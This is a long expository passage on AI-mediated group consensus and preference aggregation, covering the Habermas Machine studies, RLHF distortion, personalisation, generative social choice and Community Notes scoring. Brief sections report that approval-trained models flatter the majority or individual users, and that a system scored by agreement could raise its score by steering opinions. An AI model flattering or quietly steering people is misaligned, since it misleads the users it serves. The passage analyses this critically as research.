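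Someone can accept a statement without wanting the policy it describes. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) analyses this problem in bodies that pass a proposal unless somebody vetoes it, such as the meetings of states that govern Antarctica. The record of agreement looks the same whether a state stays silent because it mildly favours a proposal, because it opposes the proposal too weakly to block it, or because a veto would make other states less willing to cooperate with it later.

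The ratings from the DeepMind experiments are better evidence than such a record because members rated statements privately and faced no penalty for objecting. But a rating of "somewhat agree" doesn't show what the member would have preferred instead.

Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a group statement that doesn't entirely match their own view because they think it came from a fair process. Their 2026 paper defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it. A statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another would count as common ground. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) similarly notes that developers could instruct the machine to bring out disagreements.

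Summarizing a group's views is a reasonable aim for a discussion, but it makes high ratings weaker evidence that the group has found a better policy. Supporters and opponents of a smoking ban could all accept an accurate description of their dispute and be no closer to a decision. The experiments also asked members whether they personally agreed with a statement, so some ratings probably reflect support for its content, while others reflect approval of it as a summary.

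A system that developers reward for agreement might also favour existing arrangements. In a sample of 366 proposals to the Antarctic meetings, van Elteren and Kleshnina found that states adopted 80% of proposed revisions to existing arrangements at the meeting where they were submitted, compared with 38% of proposals for new ones. Bakker and colleagues' example on speed limits concludes that current limits are appropriate, and the smoking statement leaves British law as it was. Their third example, on subsidies for house prices, recommends a change, and three examples are too few to establish a tendency.

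### When people change their minds

In the 2024 experiments, members rated the policy position itself again at the end. In the first set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement had therefore increased on the policy as well as on the wording, although most groups remained divided.

Some participants' standards changed during the experiment, which makes it harder to say whether a statement was better by everyone's standards. In 30% of cases, participants said at the end of a round that their view had moved closer to the group's. If a member opposed a policy before the discussion and supports it afterwards, a statement in favour of it is better by their later standard but not by their earlier one. Bakker and colleagues' figure of 40.8% is less affected by this problem because it describes reactions to statements, not changes of position.

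Whether a change in members' positions resolves a conflict depends on its cause. If a member learns something relevant from another's reasons, their disagreement rested partly on missing information and was never irreducible. But the conflict remains when a member stops objecting only to go along with what looks like the group's view.

Tessler and colleagues ran a control experiment in which members of 75 groups read and rated each other's opinions without mediation. Seeing other people's views was not enough to increase agreement. Groups also converged when they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that a good mediating text brings people closer together whoever writes it.

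They then looked for signs that the machine was steering people. Groups that saw more statements on the majority's side of the middle opinion did not move further towards the majority. This test records which side a statement was on but not how persuasive it was, so it can't rule out persuasion by well-written arguments.

The most representative test was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people recruited to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. All the groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions, and opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the questions.

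| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The statistical evidence was stronger for the first two shifts than for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. Four of the five shifts were towards positions usually associated with the left, which matters because readers in the American survey found many models' answers left-leaning. Tessler and colleagues found no significant tendency for groups to move towards the side their statements favoured, but the estimate pointed in that direction, and a sample of this size could miss a modest effect. Every group in the assembly had a mediator, so we can't tell how much opinion would have moved without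 one.

According to their 2026 paper, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and often said they had learned about the issue and about other people's opinions. Such reports are better evidence about pressure that people notice than about influence they don't notice, since participants in Wu's experiment readily defended a choice they had never made.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a later design that tries to avoid the problem through the AI's instructions. The AI helps participants reflect on a policy, but it is told not to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise a participant's stance, or try to make anyone less extreme. The last instruction makes sense if the aim is to find what people already have in common, whereas a system that scores itself by agreement can raise its score by making people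 less extreme.

### Vague wording

A statement can also win agreement by being vague. The scoring guide for *Agora* (2026), a system for teaching people to find consensus, gives the example "the wage should be fair". Employers and unions could both support that sentence and still disagree about every actual wage. They may agree only because each has a different number in mind, which is similar to the spurious unanimity of the two duellists.

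The published statements from the DeepMind experiments take a side. The one on smoking opposes a ban in the home, a position that left one group member in disagreement, and the one on speed limits calls for stricter enforcement near schools. Outside raters also found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of the human mediators. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

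This answers the objection that the machine won by being vaguer than human mediators, but they may be vague too. A stricter test would be to have members choose between specific policies that all fit the statement they had accepted. A split over the policies would show that the statement had resolved little of their disagreement.

Larger groups may make the problem worse, because a specific claim is more likely to offend someone. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that simply enlarging the groups and aiming for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". One way to avoid this is to write several statements for different parts of the group. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) does this, and its instructions can require a single clear stance.

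In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and language models worked in pairs to agree on a description of an abstract shape. When one participant in eight was a model, about 80% of the final descriptions compared the shape to something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit. When three in four were models, only 5% did, and most listed triangles and squares instead. The models were participants rather than mediators, and nobody's values were at stake, so the result is only a reason to check whether models also affect how abstract political statements are.

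### Flattery

Training a model to win approval can teach it to flatter. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) describes how chat assistants tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. Writing one shared statement for a group limits this, because the statement can't agree with both sides of a yes-or-no question, but the model can still flatter the majority or one member.

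In Bakker and colleagues' example on house prices, the full system's statement consists almost entirely of one member's opinion, copied word for word, including "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle". That member would presumably endorse the statement, but it contains none of the argument made by the one member who opposed subsidies.

In the experiment where the researchers left out some opinions, members agreed more with statements that drew on their own opinion, but did not rate them as better written. So the system was responding to the particular group and not just producing pleasant prose. A person might agree more because the statement takes account of their reasons or because it repeats their phrases, and this experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

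In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra raises a related worry. Participants may think a machine is neutral and examine its text less critically, and they might judge the same statement differently if a person had written it. The experiment that attributed one arms proposal to either Gorbachev or Reagan makes this plausible.

Sætra also complains that the experiments measured agreement and endorsement but not whether members came to trust or respect each other. In Sætra's view, the machine may find only "a linguistic compromise" and leave the underlying tensions unaddressed. In their 2026 reply, Tessler and colleagues accept that private, anonymous mediation gives people little chance to build trust, but argue that it also frees them from pressure to say what others want to hear. They add that nobody yet knows whether a group needs trust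 to produce a good proposal or to stand by it later.

Some critics reject consensus as the goal of deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that one of them, Volpe, argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. If so, people's endorsement of the machine's statements does not measure how well they deliberated, although it is still evidence of what they could accept.

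### Small groups and selected questions

All these groups were small. If each member independently has the same chance of agreeing to a statement, a 41% success rate for groups of five implies an 84% chance for each person. The success rate would then fall to 17% for groups of ten and to about one in 60 million for groups of a hundred. Real people's reactions are correlated, so the rate would fall more slowly.

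In 2026, Tessler and colleagues suggested handling a thousand people by dividing them into a hundred groups of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each group, then merge the statements ten at a time, and finally merge the results. They have not yet tested this. Each merger could drop a phrase that had made a statement acceptable to someone, so people who agreed with their own group's statement might not agree with the final one.

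The choice of questions matters at least as much as group size. Bakker and colleagues had a model generate 3,500 questions and removed 578 by hand. They excluded questions likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views, for instance about race, religion or disability, which probably removed some of the hardest conflicts. They also excluded questions too broad or too specific for reasonable people to disagree about, which removed some easy agreement.

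About half of the rounds in 2022 were undivided from the start, compared with 23% in the main 2024 experiments. The same company ran both studies in the same country with groups of similar size, so the difference presumably comes mostly from the choice of questions. Neither figure measures how often five British people agree about politics in general.

### Work by other researchers

Independent tests with real people are scarce. In *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025), three chatbots proposed agreements to a pair of students who held different positions. Both students accepted ChatGPT's proposal after one or two attempts. Because the study tested only one pair, it is closer to a demonstration than a replication.

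Other studies use models instead of the people concerned to judge the statements. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared the Habermas Machine's election with a simpler method that picks the best of N drafts by a fairness score. The simpler method did better on that score and improved as the number of drafts grew to about 20, while the election did not clearly improve with more drafts. This fits Chooi and colleagues' doubts about the voting rule, but the test favored the simpler method because that method chose drafts by a similar measure.

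*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because the original design requires people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, which limits how many will take part. Delegation saves that effort but makes the result depend on a model's prediction of what each person would accept. The Habermas Machine also uses predictions to simulate its elections, but group members then rank the winning statements themselves and can reject them.

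How well a model writes affects how many of its statements everyone accepts. Both DeepMind systems used Chinchilla, a model from 2022, when special training mattered more than size. Bakker and colleagues found that a 1.4-billion-parameter model with this training beat a 70-billion-parameter model without it in about three-quarters of comparisons. In 2024, the specially trained Chinchilla still did better than Google's much newer Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was given only instructions. Today's models are far stronger, so that comparison may no longer hold.

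The virtual citizens' assembly is the published test of the Habermas Machine that comes closest to real political use, but its conclusions were not binding. People who know that a statement will become policy have a reason to misstate their opinions. A member who would accept a small tax rise might write that any rise is intolerable, hoping for a statement that recommends no rise. Tessler and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that the machine treats opinions as sincere, and that repeat users may learn to manipulate the result.

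## What is lost when everyone must share one output

Even when people don't need a shared text, they often get much the same answer from a chatbot, because developers train each model on many people's comparisons at once. The cost of sharing is what people lose on average when they all get the best common output instead of their own favourites. If u_i(X) is the value of output X to person i, the cost is

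average over people of [max over X of u_i(X)] − max over X of [average over people of u_i(X)].

The first term is the average value people get when each person receives their own favourite output. The second is the highest average value possible when everyone receives the same output. The loss from sharing is the difference between them. It is never negative, and it is zero only if some output is everyone's favourite or tied for it.

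The three teachers rate their favourite phone rules 7, 7 and 6, an average of 6.7. The best shared drafts, A and C, both average 5, so sharing one draft lowers the average by 1.7 points. Draft E, the later plan that all three rate 7, would eliminate this loss. These averages again treat one person's points as equal to another's.

### The same disagreements at different costs

Suppose half of a chatbot's users like short answers and half like long ones. The table shows four hypothetical sets of ratings they might give, out of 10, to a short, a medium and a long answer.

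| | Users who like short answers | Users who like long answers | Best common answer | Cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild tastes | 9, 8.5, 8 | 8, 8.5, 9 | Any of them (8.5) | 0.5 |
| Strong tastes | 9, 5, 1 | 1, 5, 9 | Any of them (5) | 4 |
| Strong tastes, good compromise | 9, 8, 1 | 1, 8, 9 | Medium (8) | 1 |
| Strong tastes, poor compromise | 9, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 9 | Short or long (5) | 4 |

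In every row, the two groups disagree on all three comparisons, so no answer dominates another. But the loss from sharing one answer is eight times as large in the second row as in the first. The rankings are the same in every row, so a researcher who saw only rankings could not tell the rows apart.

A high rate of disagreement among annotators is therefore weak evidence that personalised answers would help much. Data on how strongly annotators prefer one answer are more useful. In the MultiPref sample, fewer than half of the diverging pairs had significant preferences on both sides.

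### Distortion

Even the best common output is hard to find from comparisons, because they show which output a person prefers but not by how much. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss, which adds to the loss from sharing one output. They assign every output a value between 0 and 1 for each person. A training method's distortion is the highest average value that any single model could deliver, divided by the average value that the trained model delivers, in the population where this ratio is largest. The best possible distortion is 1, and a distortion of 4 means that people may get only a quarter of the average value that the best single model would give them.

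Each person chooses between two outputs by a Bradley–Terry rule, in which a number β multiplies the difference in how much that person values them. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the output they value more.

Suppose β is 10, and 10% of users rely on a screen reader that can read answer A but not answer B. A is worth 1 to them and B is worth 0. The other 90% get nothing from A and 0.03 from B, which looks slightly neater. The screen-reader users almost always choose A. The others choose B 57% of the time, which is enough for B to win 52% of all comparisons. But A is worth 0.1 on average and B only 0.027, so a method that picks the winner delivers about a quarter of the value that A would.

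If the chance of choosing an output rose in a straight line with its value, counting votes would work as well as adding up values. The Bradley–Terry curve is nearly straight for weak preferences but flattens for strong ones. For example, a screen-reader user's preference is 33 times as strong as another user's, but it moves the probability of their choice only about 7 times as far from 50%.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

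(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

however many people take part.

| β | Chance of choosing an output worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, as a share of the achievable average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably. When people with weak preferences sometimes choose the output they value less, the split in votes gives some information about how strong their preferences are. If everyone always chose the output they valued more, a slight preference and a strong one would produce the same vote.

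Training methods differ in how close they come to this limit. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and its distortion is the same as that of RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) instead searches for a random mix of outputs that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons.

| Method | No limit on changing the starting model | Must stay close to the starting model |
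|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about β and a multiple of β² | At least exponential in β, and unlimited for some ways of choosing pairs |
| NLHF | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Lower limit for any method, with one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The right-hand column is closer to practice. There NLHF keeps its guarantee, while RLHF can do far worse.

These are worst cases, and the ratios depend on where the scale puts zero. If the 90% in the example valued A at 0.5 and B at 0.53, picking B would still lose 0.073 points on average, but the ratio would fall from 3.7 to 1.15. A chatbot whose answers are all fairly useful to everyone is probably far from the worst case.

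### When training picks the middle

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which RLHF and DPO favour an output with a low average value. In the example, three equally common types of reader compare summaries of three lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
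| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

With β at 1, the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons against each of the others. Standard training follows the Borda count, so it ranks the medium summary first even though that summary has the lowest average. This is a mistake if the aim is the highest average, but not necessarily if the aim is to give every reader something. Only the medium summary does that, since each of the others gives two types of reader nothing.

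Sharing one summary lowers the average much more here than choosing the medium one does. If each type got its favourite, the average would be 3, which is 1.67 more than the best common summary gives. Choosing the medium summary instead of the short or long one loses only another 0.33.

The ranking can also depend on the menu, as it did when the chatbot wrote a near-copy of draft C. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, raising one response's share of the menu from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two comes first, even with unlimited data.

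Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn average values from anonymous comparisons. A developer can learn them if it knows what every type of user chose on each pair, and the method Shirali and colleagues propose uses only the pairs on which all types made the same choice. Suppose one type values A above B by 2 and another values B above A by 1, again with β at 1. The first type chooses A 88% of the time and the second 27%, so both choose A in 24% of cases and both choose B in 9%. The ratio of these shares is e, or about 2.7, and its natural logarithm is 1, which is the first type's preference for A minus the second's preference for B. The developer can therefore tell from the unanimous choices that A has the higher total value, even though the second type prefers B.

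In this example, the other 68% of the data goes unused, and the share would grow with more types. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that trains the chatbot directly on comparisons can use this data and be sure of reaching the right answer with enough data. Training a separate reward model for each type would avoid the problem but would take more resources.

### Different outputs for different groups

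A developer that knows something about its users can give different groups different outputs. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend NLHF to do this when groups overlap, so one person might belong to both "over 60" and "programmer". They tested the method on comparisons simulated from people's real ratings of four coffees. In the group that did worst, distortion averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with ordinary NLHF. Members of that group therefore got about 93% of what the best single coffee or mix of coffees would have given them, up from 78%.

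Grouping helps most when the members of each group want the same thing. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if nearly all members share a favourite output, the group's distortion approaches 1 as data accumulate. If membership is unrelated to taste, grouping does not improve the worst-case guarantee.

In theory, having to offer everyone the same model can even make every user worse off. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that compete for users but also have their own interests in what users do. Suppose company 1 gains 1 when Uma learns the facts about a medicine and loses 2 when Vik does, while company 2 gains 1 when Vik learns them and loses 2 when Uma does. If the companies can personalise their models, company 1 informs Uma and company 2 informs Vik. If each must offer one model to everyone, informing one user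 means informing both, at a net loss of 1, so neither company informs anyone. Both users would prefer the personalised models. The argument assumes that users can tell which model serves them best, which may be hard with medical facts.

### Personalisation tested on real users

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested whether people prefer a chatbot trained on their own past ratings. The ratings came from PRISM, for which 1,500 people in 75 countries had scored answers from 21 language models in 2023. Two years later, 530 of them returned and talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which:

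- a standard Llama model
- a Llama model with a description of the user added to its instructions
- a Llama model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together
- the same kind of trained model with an added code for each user, learned from that person's ratings

Participants preferred both trained models to the other two, but the model with individual codes was only marginally better than the one trained on pooled ratings. Most of the gain therefore came from learning what this varied group liked in general.

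The small difference doesn't prove that people lose little by sharing one output. PRISM has an average of about 46 ratings per person, which may be too few to learn someone's tastes, and those tastes may have changed in two years. Participants also wrote their own requests, and Kirk and colleagues point out that a model trained on pooled ratings can learn which answers suit which kinds of request, so it may already partly adapt to the people who tend to make them. The result is better evidence about one method of personalisation than about how much people would gain from their ideal answers.

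People can also prefer an answer that doesn't benefit them. Both trained models flattered users more, wrote longer answers and did more to build a relationship with them. People favored this in short tests, but Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects. Participants said they would rather have a chatbot ask about their preferences than infer them from their chats or demographic data.

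Models still predict individual choices imperfectly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models predict which answer suits a particular user. Even the best frontier model scored below 76% accuracy in every subject area. Models given no information about the user also did better than chance, partly because individual preferences overlap with general ones.

If everyone in the five-country survey had received the default answer, it would not have been the person's favourite in 39% of American choices and 65% of Indian ones. We can't tell how much people would have lost, because they only picked a favourite.

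### A few statements instead of one

A short list of texts, with each person represented by one of them, is a middle option between one text for everybody and one text per person. *Generative Social Choice*, first published by Fish, Gölz and colleagues in 2023, describes a way to write such a list, or slate, with a guarantee for every sizeable group. The statements on a slate may contradict each other, unlike the consensus statements in the DeepMind experiments.

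The guarantee is balanced justified representation (BJR). Suppose n people share a slate of k statements. Assign each person i to a statement ω(i), so that every statement has n/k people, up to rounding. The slate satisfies BJR if some assignment of this kind leaves no group S, alternative statement α and rating level θ for which all of the following hold:

- |S| ≥ n/k
- u_i(α) ≥ θ for every i in S
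- u_i(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

With 100 people and five statements, a group needs 20 members to have a claim. If 20 people would all rate some possible statement "excellent", at least one of them must be assigned a statement they rate at least that highly.

This is a modest guarantee, since the other 19 may still be dissatisfied. With a slate of one statement, BJR can also allow a statement that another strictly dominates. Suppose two people rate the chosen statement 2 and 6, and would rate another 3 and 7. Both would prefer the other statement, but the chosen one satisfies BJR because no single level θ is above both 2 and 6 and at or below both 3 and 7. Fish and colleagues show that a stronger rule, which would forbid any change that all members of a large enough group prefer, can be impossible to satisfy.

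To build a slate of five for 100 people, their procedure repeats two steps:

1. Among the people without a statement, find the statement that does best with its 20 keenest supporters, judged by the lowest rating among those 20.
2. Add it to the slate, assign it to those 20 people and set them aside.

If the ratings are correct and the search is perfect, the result always satisfies BJR. Suppose 20 people would all rate some statement at 5 or more. When the procedure first assigns one of them a statement, all 20 are still unassigned, so it could have chosen the statement they like. The statement it chose must do at least as well, so everyone assigned to it, including that person, rates it at 5 or more.

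### The abortion study

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the procedure on opinions about abortion. They recruited 100 US residents who matched the population in gender and 2020 vote. Participants described their views at length and rated five example statements. The language model GPT-4o predicted how they would rate new statements and wrote candidate statements for groups with similar views. It was poor at finding these groups, so the researchers used a standard clustering method instead.

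Three of the five resulting statements say that abortion should be legal and a woman's own decision. One says it should be illegal in most cases. The last accepts abortion when the mother's life is in danger or after rape or incest, and calls for education to prevent unwanted pregnancies. Each statement stands for a fifth of the population, so the three similar statements show how common their view is.

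A new sample of 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). They also rated five statements that GPT-4o had written in a single step from all the original responses. For each slate, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement, choosing the assignment with the highest average rating.

| | Slate from the procedure | Slate written in one step |
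|---|---|---|
| Average rating of assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People who rated it "exceptionally" (6) | 54 | 50 |
| People who rated it "excellently" (5) | 30 | 28 |
| People who rated it below "well" (3) | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a BJR complaint (20 needed) | 5 | 9 |

The last row counts only complaints that favour a statement from the other slate, so it can't prove that either slate satisfies BJR. The ratings are impressive, but partly because the assignment was based on the same people's ratings. The procedure's advantage over the one-step slate is also small.

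The average rating across all ten statements and all participants was 2.74. The best single statement must average at least that, so having five statements instead of one improved the average rating by at most about 2.6 points. Anyone could calculate the exact improvement from the public responses.

The conflict over abortion itself remains. The 20 people assigned to the statement against legal abortion rated the three statements in favour very poorly. A slate of statements can give nearly everyone a text that expresses their view, but a legislature still has to choose one law.

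Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia extended the method in a 2025 sequel, also called *Generative Social Choice*. It limits the total length of the slate instead of the number of statements, so a large group can have one long statement or several short ones. It also weakens the guarantee to allow for mistaken predictions. Suppose predicted ratings are never wrong by more than 1 point and everything else works perfectly. The method then guarantees only that no large enough group has a statement that all its members rate at θ or more while rating their assigned statements below θ − 2. Two points is a large gap on a seven-point scale, so the guarantee still permits a lot of dissatisfaction.

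### Predicted ratings and real ones

When Fish and colleagues hid one of a participant's five ratings of the example statements, GPT-4o's prediction of it was off by 0.93 points on average. When the participant had rated two statements differently, GPT-4o put them in the right order 87% of the time. It had unusually good information, including the participant's written opinions and other four ratings. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that models are weak at predicting preferences over new statements, especially on contested topics, where generative social choice would be most valuable.

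The sequel also relied on predictions for its evaluation. Its slates averaged 3.4 to 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6, against 2.5 to 3.3 for simpler methods, but these ratings came from GPT-4o, not from people. The researchers used one prompt to build the slates and another to judge them. The two prompts' ratings had a fairly low correlation even though both were meant to predict the same people's opinions, so at least one prompt must have predicted them poorly.

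Other researchers test digital twins, which are models told to answer as particular people. In one study cited by *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), twins based on long interviews with 1,000 people matched those people's answers almost as well as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The paper's own twins, built from the demographic and personality data of 341 people, did not change their beliefs the way those people did. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), twins were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, even counting only the half of the questions on which the model was confident.

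Digital twins can match people's average rating and still give a wrong estimate of how often everyone agrees. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins in Simulating Health Care System* (2025) found that twins' answers about trust in health care clustered near the middle of the scale. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins matched people's average judgement of fairness but varied less. Suppose people's ratings of a statement average 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a rating of 4 or more counts as acceptance. Five random people would all accept the statement 23% of the time. Five twins whose ratings had the same average but a standard deviation of 1 would all accept it 42% of the time.

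Twins can also exaggerate conflict. In the same study, the link between being conservative and opposing regulation was stronger among twins than among real people. A developer who relied on such twins might overestimate agreement within each political camp and underestimate agreement between them.

In PRISM-X, GPT-4o simulated each participant and ranked the four chatbots in roughly the same order as people did overall. But it predicted individual judgements far less well than participants' own repeated judgements would have. These simulations may be good enough for finding out which chatbot is most popular, but not whether anyone objects to an answer.

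### When models deliberate in people's place

Predicting how a group will end up after a discussion is harder still. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compares 100 human groups with groups of AI agents. The people had discussed the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which players decide which of several cards they must turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with one participant's answer from before the discussion, and the agents then talked among themselves. Shao ran one model, from the company DeepSeek, in both ordinary chat mode and reasoning mode.

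| Share of groups that ended in full agreement | People | Agents, chat mode | Agents, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 groups | 24% | 86% | 96% |
| The 45 groups in which every person spoke | 51% | 85% | 96% |

The first row exaggerates the difference because about a fifth of the people never posted a message, and one silent member whose old answer differed from the others' was enough to break the agreement. The second row is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still 34 to 44 percentage points. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model from another family, also agreed too often, in 66% of all groups.

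The agents could agree and still be wrong. When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with neutral words, 99% of the groups in reasoning mode still agreed, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

The agents seem to agree for different reasons in the two modes. When agents in chat mode could not see each other's messages, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it depended on exchanging messages. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, so the agents mostly reached the same answer separately. This is less surprising when one model plays every member of the group.

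The puzzle has a correct answer, so these results don't show how often agents would agree about values. Shao also ran a small test on a question with no correct answer, based on five groups of students who discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. The agents changed their opinions less than the students had. With only 20 students, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that researchers can't correct simulated agreement by subtracting a fixed amount.

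One alternative is to collect human labels where predictions are most likely to be wrong. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose which comparisons to send to humans, which can prioritize people whose preferences the model predicts badly. Training with true labels for 20% of comparisons and predictions for the rest recovered 75% to 86% of the gap between using only predictions and using only true labels. However, the people in this experiment were invented, so even the "true" labels were synthetic.

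For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest having participants vote on the finished slate alongside statements written by other participants. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a BJR complaint. This check would catch a slate that failed to represent a sizeable group, as long as someone had written a statement that the group preferred.

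## Deployed systems that look for agreement across groups

Some organisations already collect votes from many people and look for texts supported by people who usually disagree, a method researchers call bridging. The largest example is Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes to correct or explain misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to choose which ones everybody sees. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) counts about 1.4 million people who had written or rated at least one note by June 2026. AI systems now write about half of the notes that X displays, so the ratings also show what readers who usually disagree think of AI outputs.

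### How Community Notes scores a note

A rater marks a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues describe in *Birdwatch* (2022), predicts the rating that person u gives to note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's own helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint, which raises the prediction when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

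1. The algorithm starts with nothing but the ratings. Nobody tells it who is on the left or the right.
2. It searches for the values of all these terms that bring the predictions closest to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. People who rate notes alike get similar viewpoints, and in practice negative numbers go with the left and positive ones with the right.
3. If a note's own term i_n reaches 0.40, X can display the note. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, lists further conditions, for example that the note's viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

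Suppose the baseline is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and raters have a viewpoint of −1 in the left camp and +1 in the right camp. If we ignore the penalty for now, a note's own term is the average of the two camps' helpful shares, minus the baseline. Its viewpoint is half the gap between those shares.

| | Left camp: helpful | Right camp: helpful | Helpful overall | Note's own term | Note's viewpoint |
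|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 95 of 100 | 1 of 10 | 87% | 0.225 | −0.425 |
| Note 2 | 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 75% | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Note 3 | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 70% | 0.40 | −0.30 |

An early version of the system simply required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful." It would have accepted Note 1, which most raters liked only because most of them came from the left, and rejected Note 2. The newer algorithm rejects Note 1 and accepts Note 2.

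Note 3 also reaches 0.40, although only 8 of the 20 raters on the right found it helpful. Unanimous support on the left makes up for weak support on the right. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) says the threshold requires sufficiently high predicted ratings in both camps, but in this example 40% support in one camp can be enough.

Survey results from the real system look rather like Note 3. When Wojcik and colleagues showed notes chosen by the algorithm to Twitter users who were not contributors, nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found them helpful. If five Democrats and five Republicans judged a note independently at those rates, all ten would find it helpful about 1% of the time. Still, in an earlier wave of the survey, the algorithm's choices scored about three percentage points higher than the 84% rule's among Democrats and ten points higher among Republicans.

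### Why X displays so few notes

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that 9.4% of notes reach the "helpful" standard. Another 87.1% remain at "needs more ratings", and about 3.5% count as "not helpful". The helpful share has broadly declined since May 2024. Laprevotte cites a similar figure of 6% for Meta, which runs its own version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

Divided people may be able to agree on more than one note in ten, because most of the other nine have had too few readers. The penalty in step 2 pulls every note's term towards zero, and Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as adding about nine ratings that contribute nothing. With k real ratings, a note's term is multiplied by k/(k + 9). Note 2 has 40 ratings, so its term falls from 0.45 to 0.37, and X would not display it. It would need about 72 ratings of the same kind to reach 0.40.

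Many real notes are in this position. Laprevotte found that, of 529,847 undecided notes that met all the main conditions except the 0.40 threshold, a third would pass if they kept receiving ratings like those they already had. Most will not get those ratings. Among such notes that were at least 180 days old, 44% had received no ratings after the first day from raters whose votes count. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X, reports that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than the ten ratings that are in effect needed for display.

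Leaving out the undecided notes creates the opposite distortion. About 73% of the notes with a verdict are rated helpful, but that figure excludes many of the notes people disagreed over. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a separate filter holds back notes whose early support comes mainly from one side, even if most ratings are positive. These notes stay under "needs more ratings", along with notes that hardly anyone has read.

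Estimates also differ when posts are counted instead of notes. Laprevotte cites a finding that X never displays a note on 91% of posts with at least one proposed note. But *Fact-check?* (2026) studied posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. Of the 4,565 with a proposed note, X displayed one on 968 (21%). Such posts probably have more readers, and so more raters.

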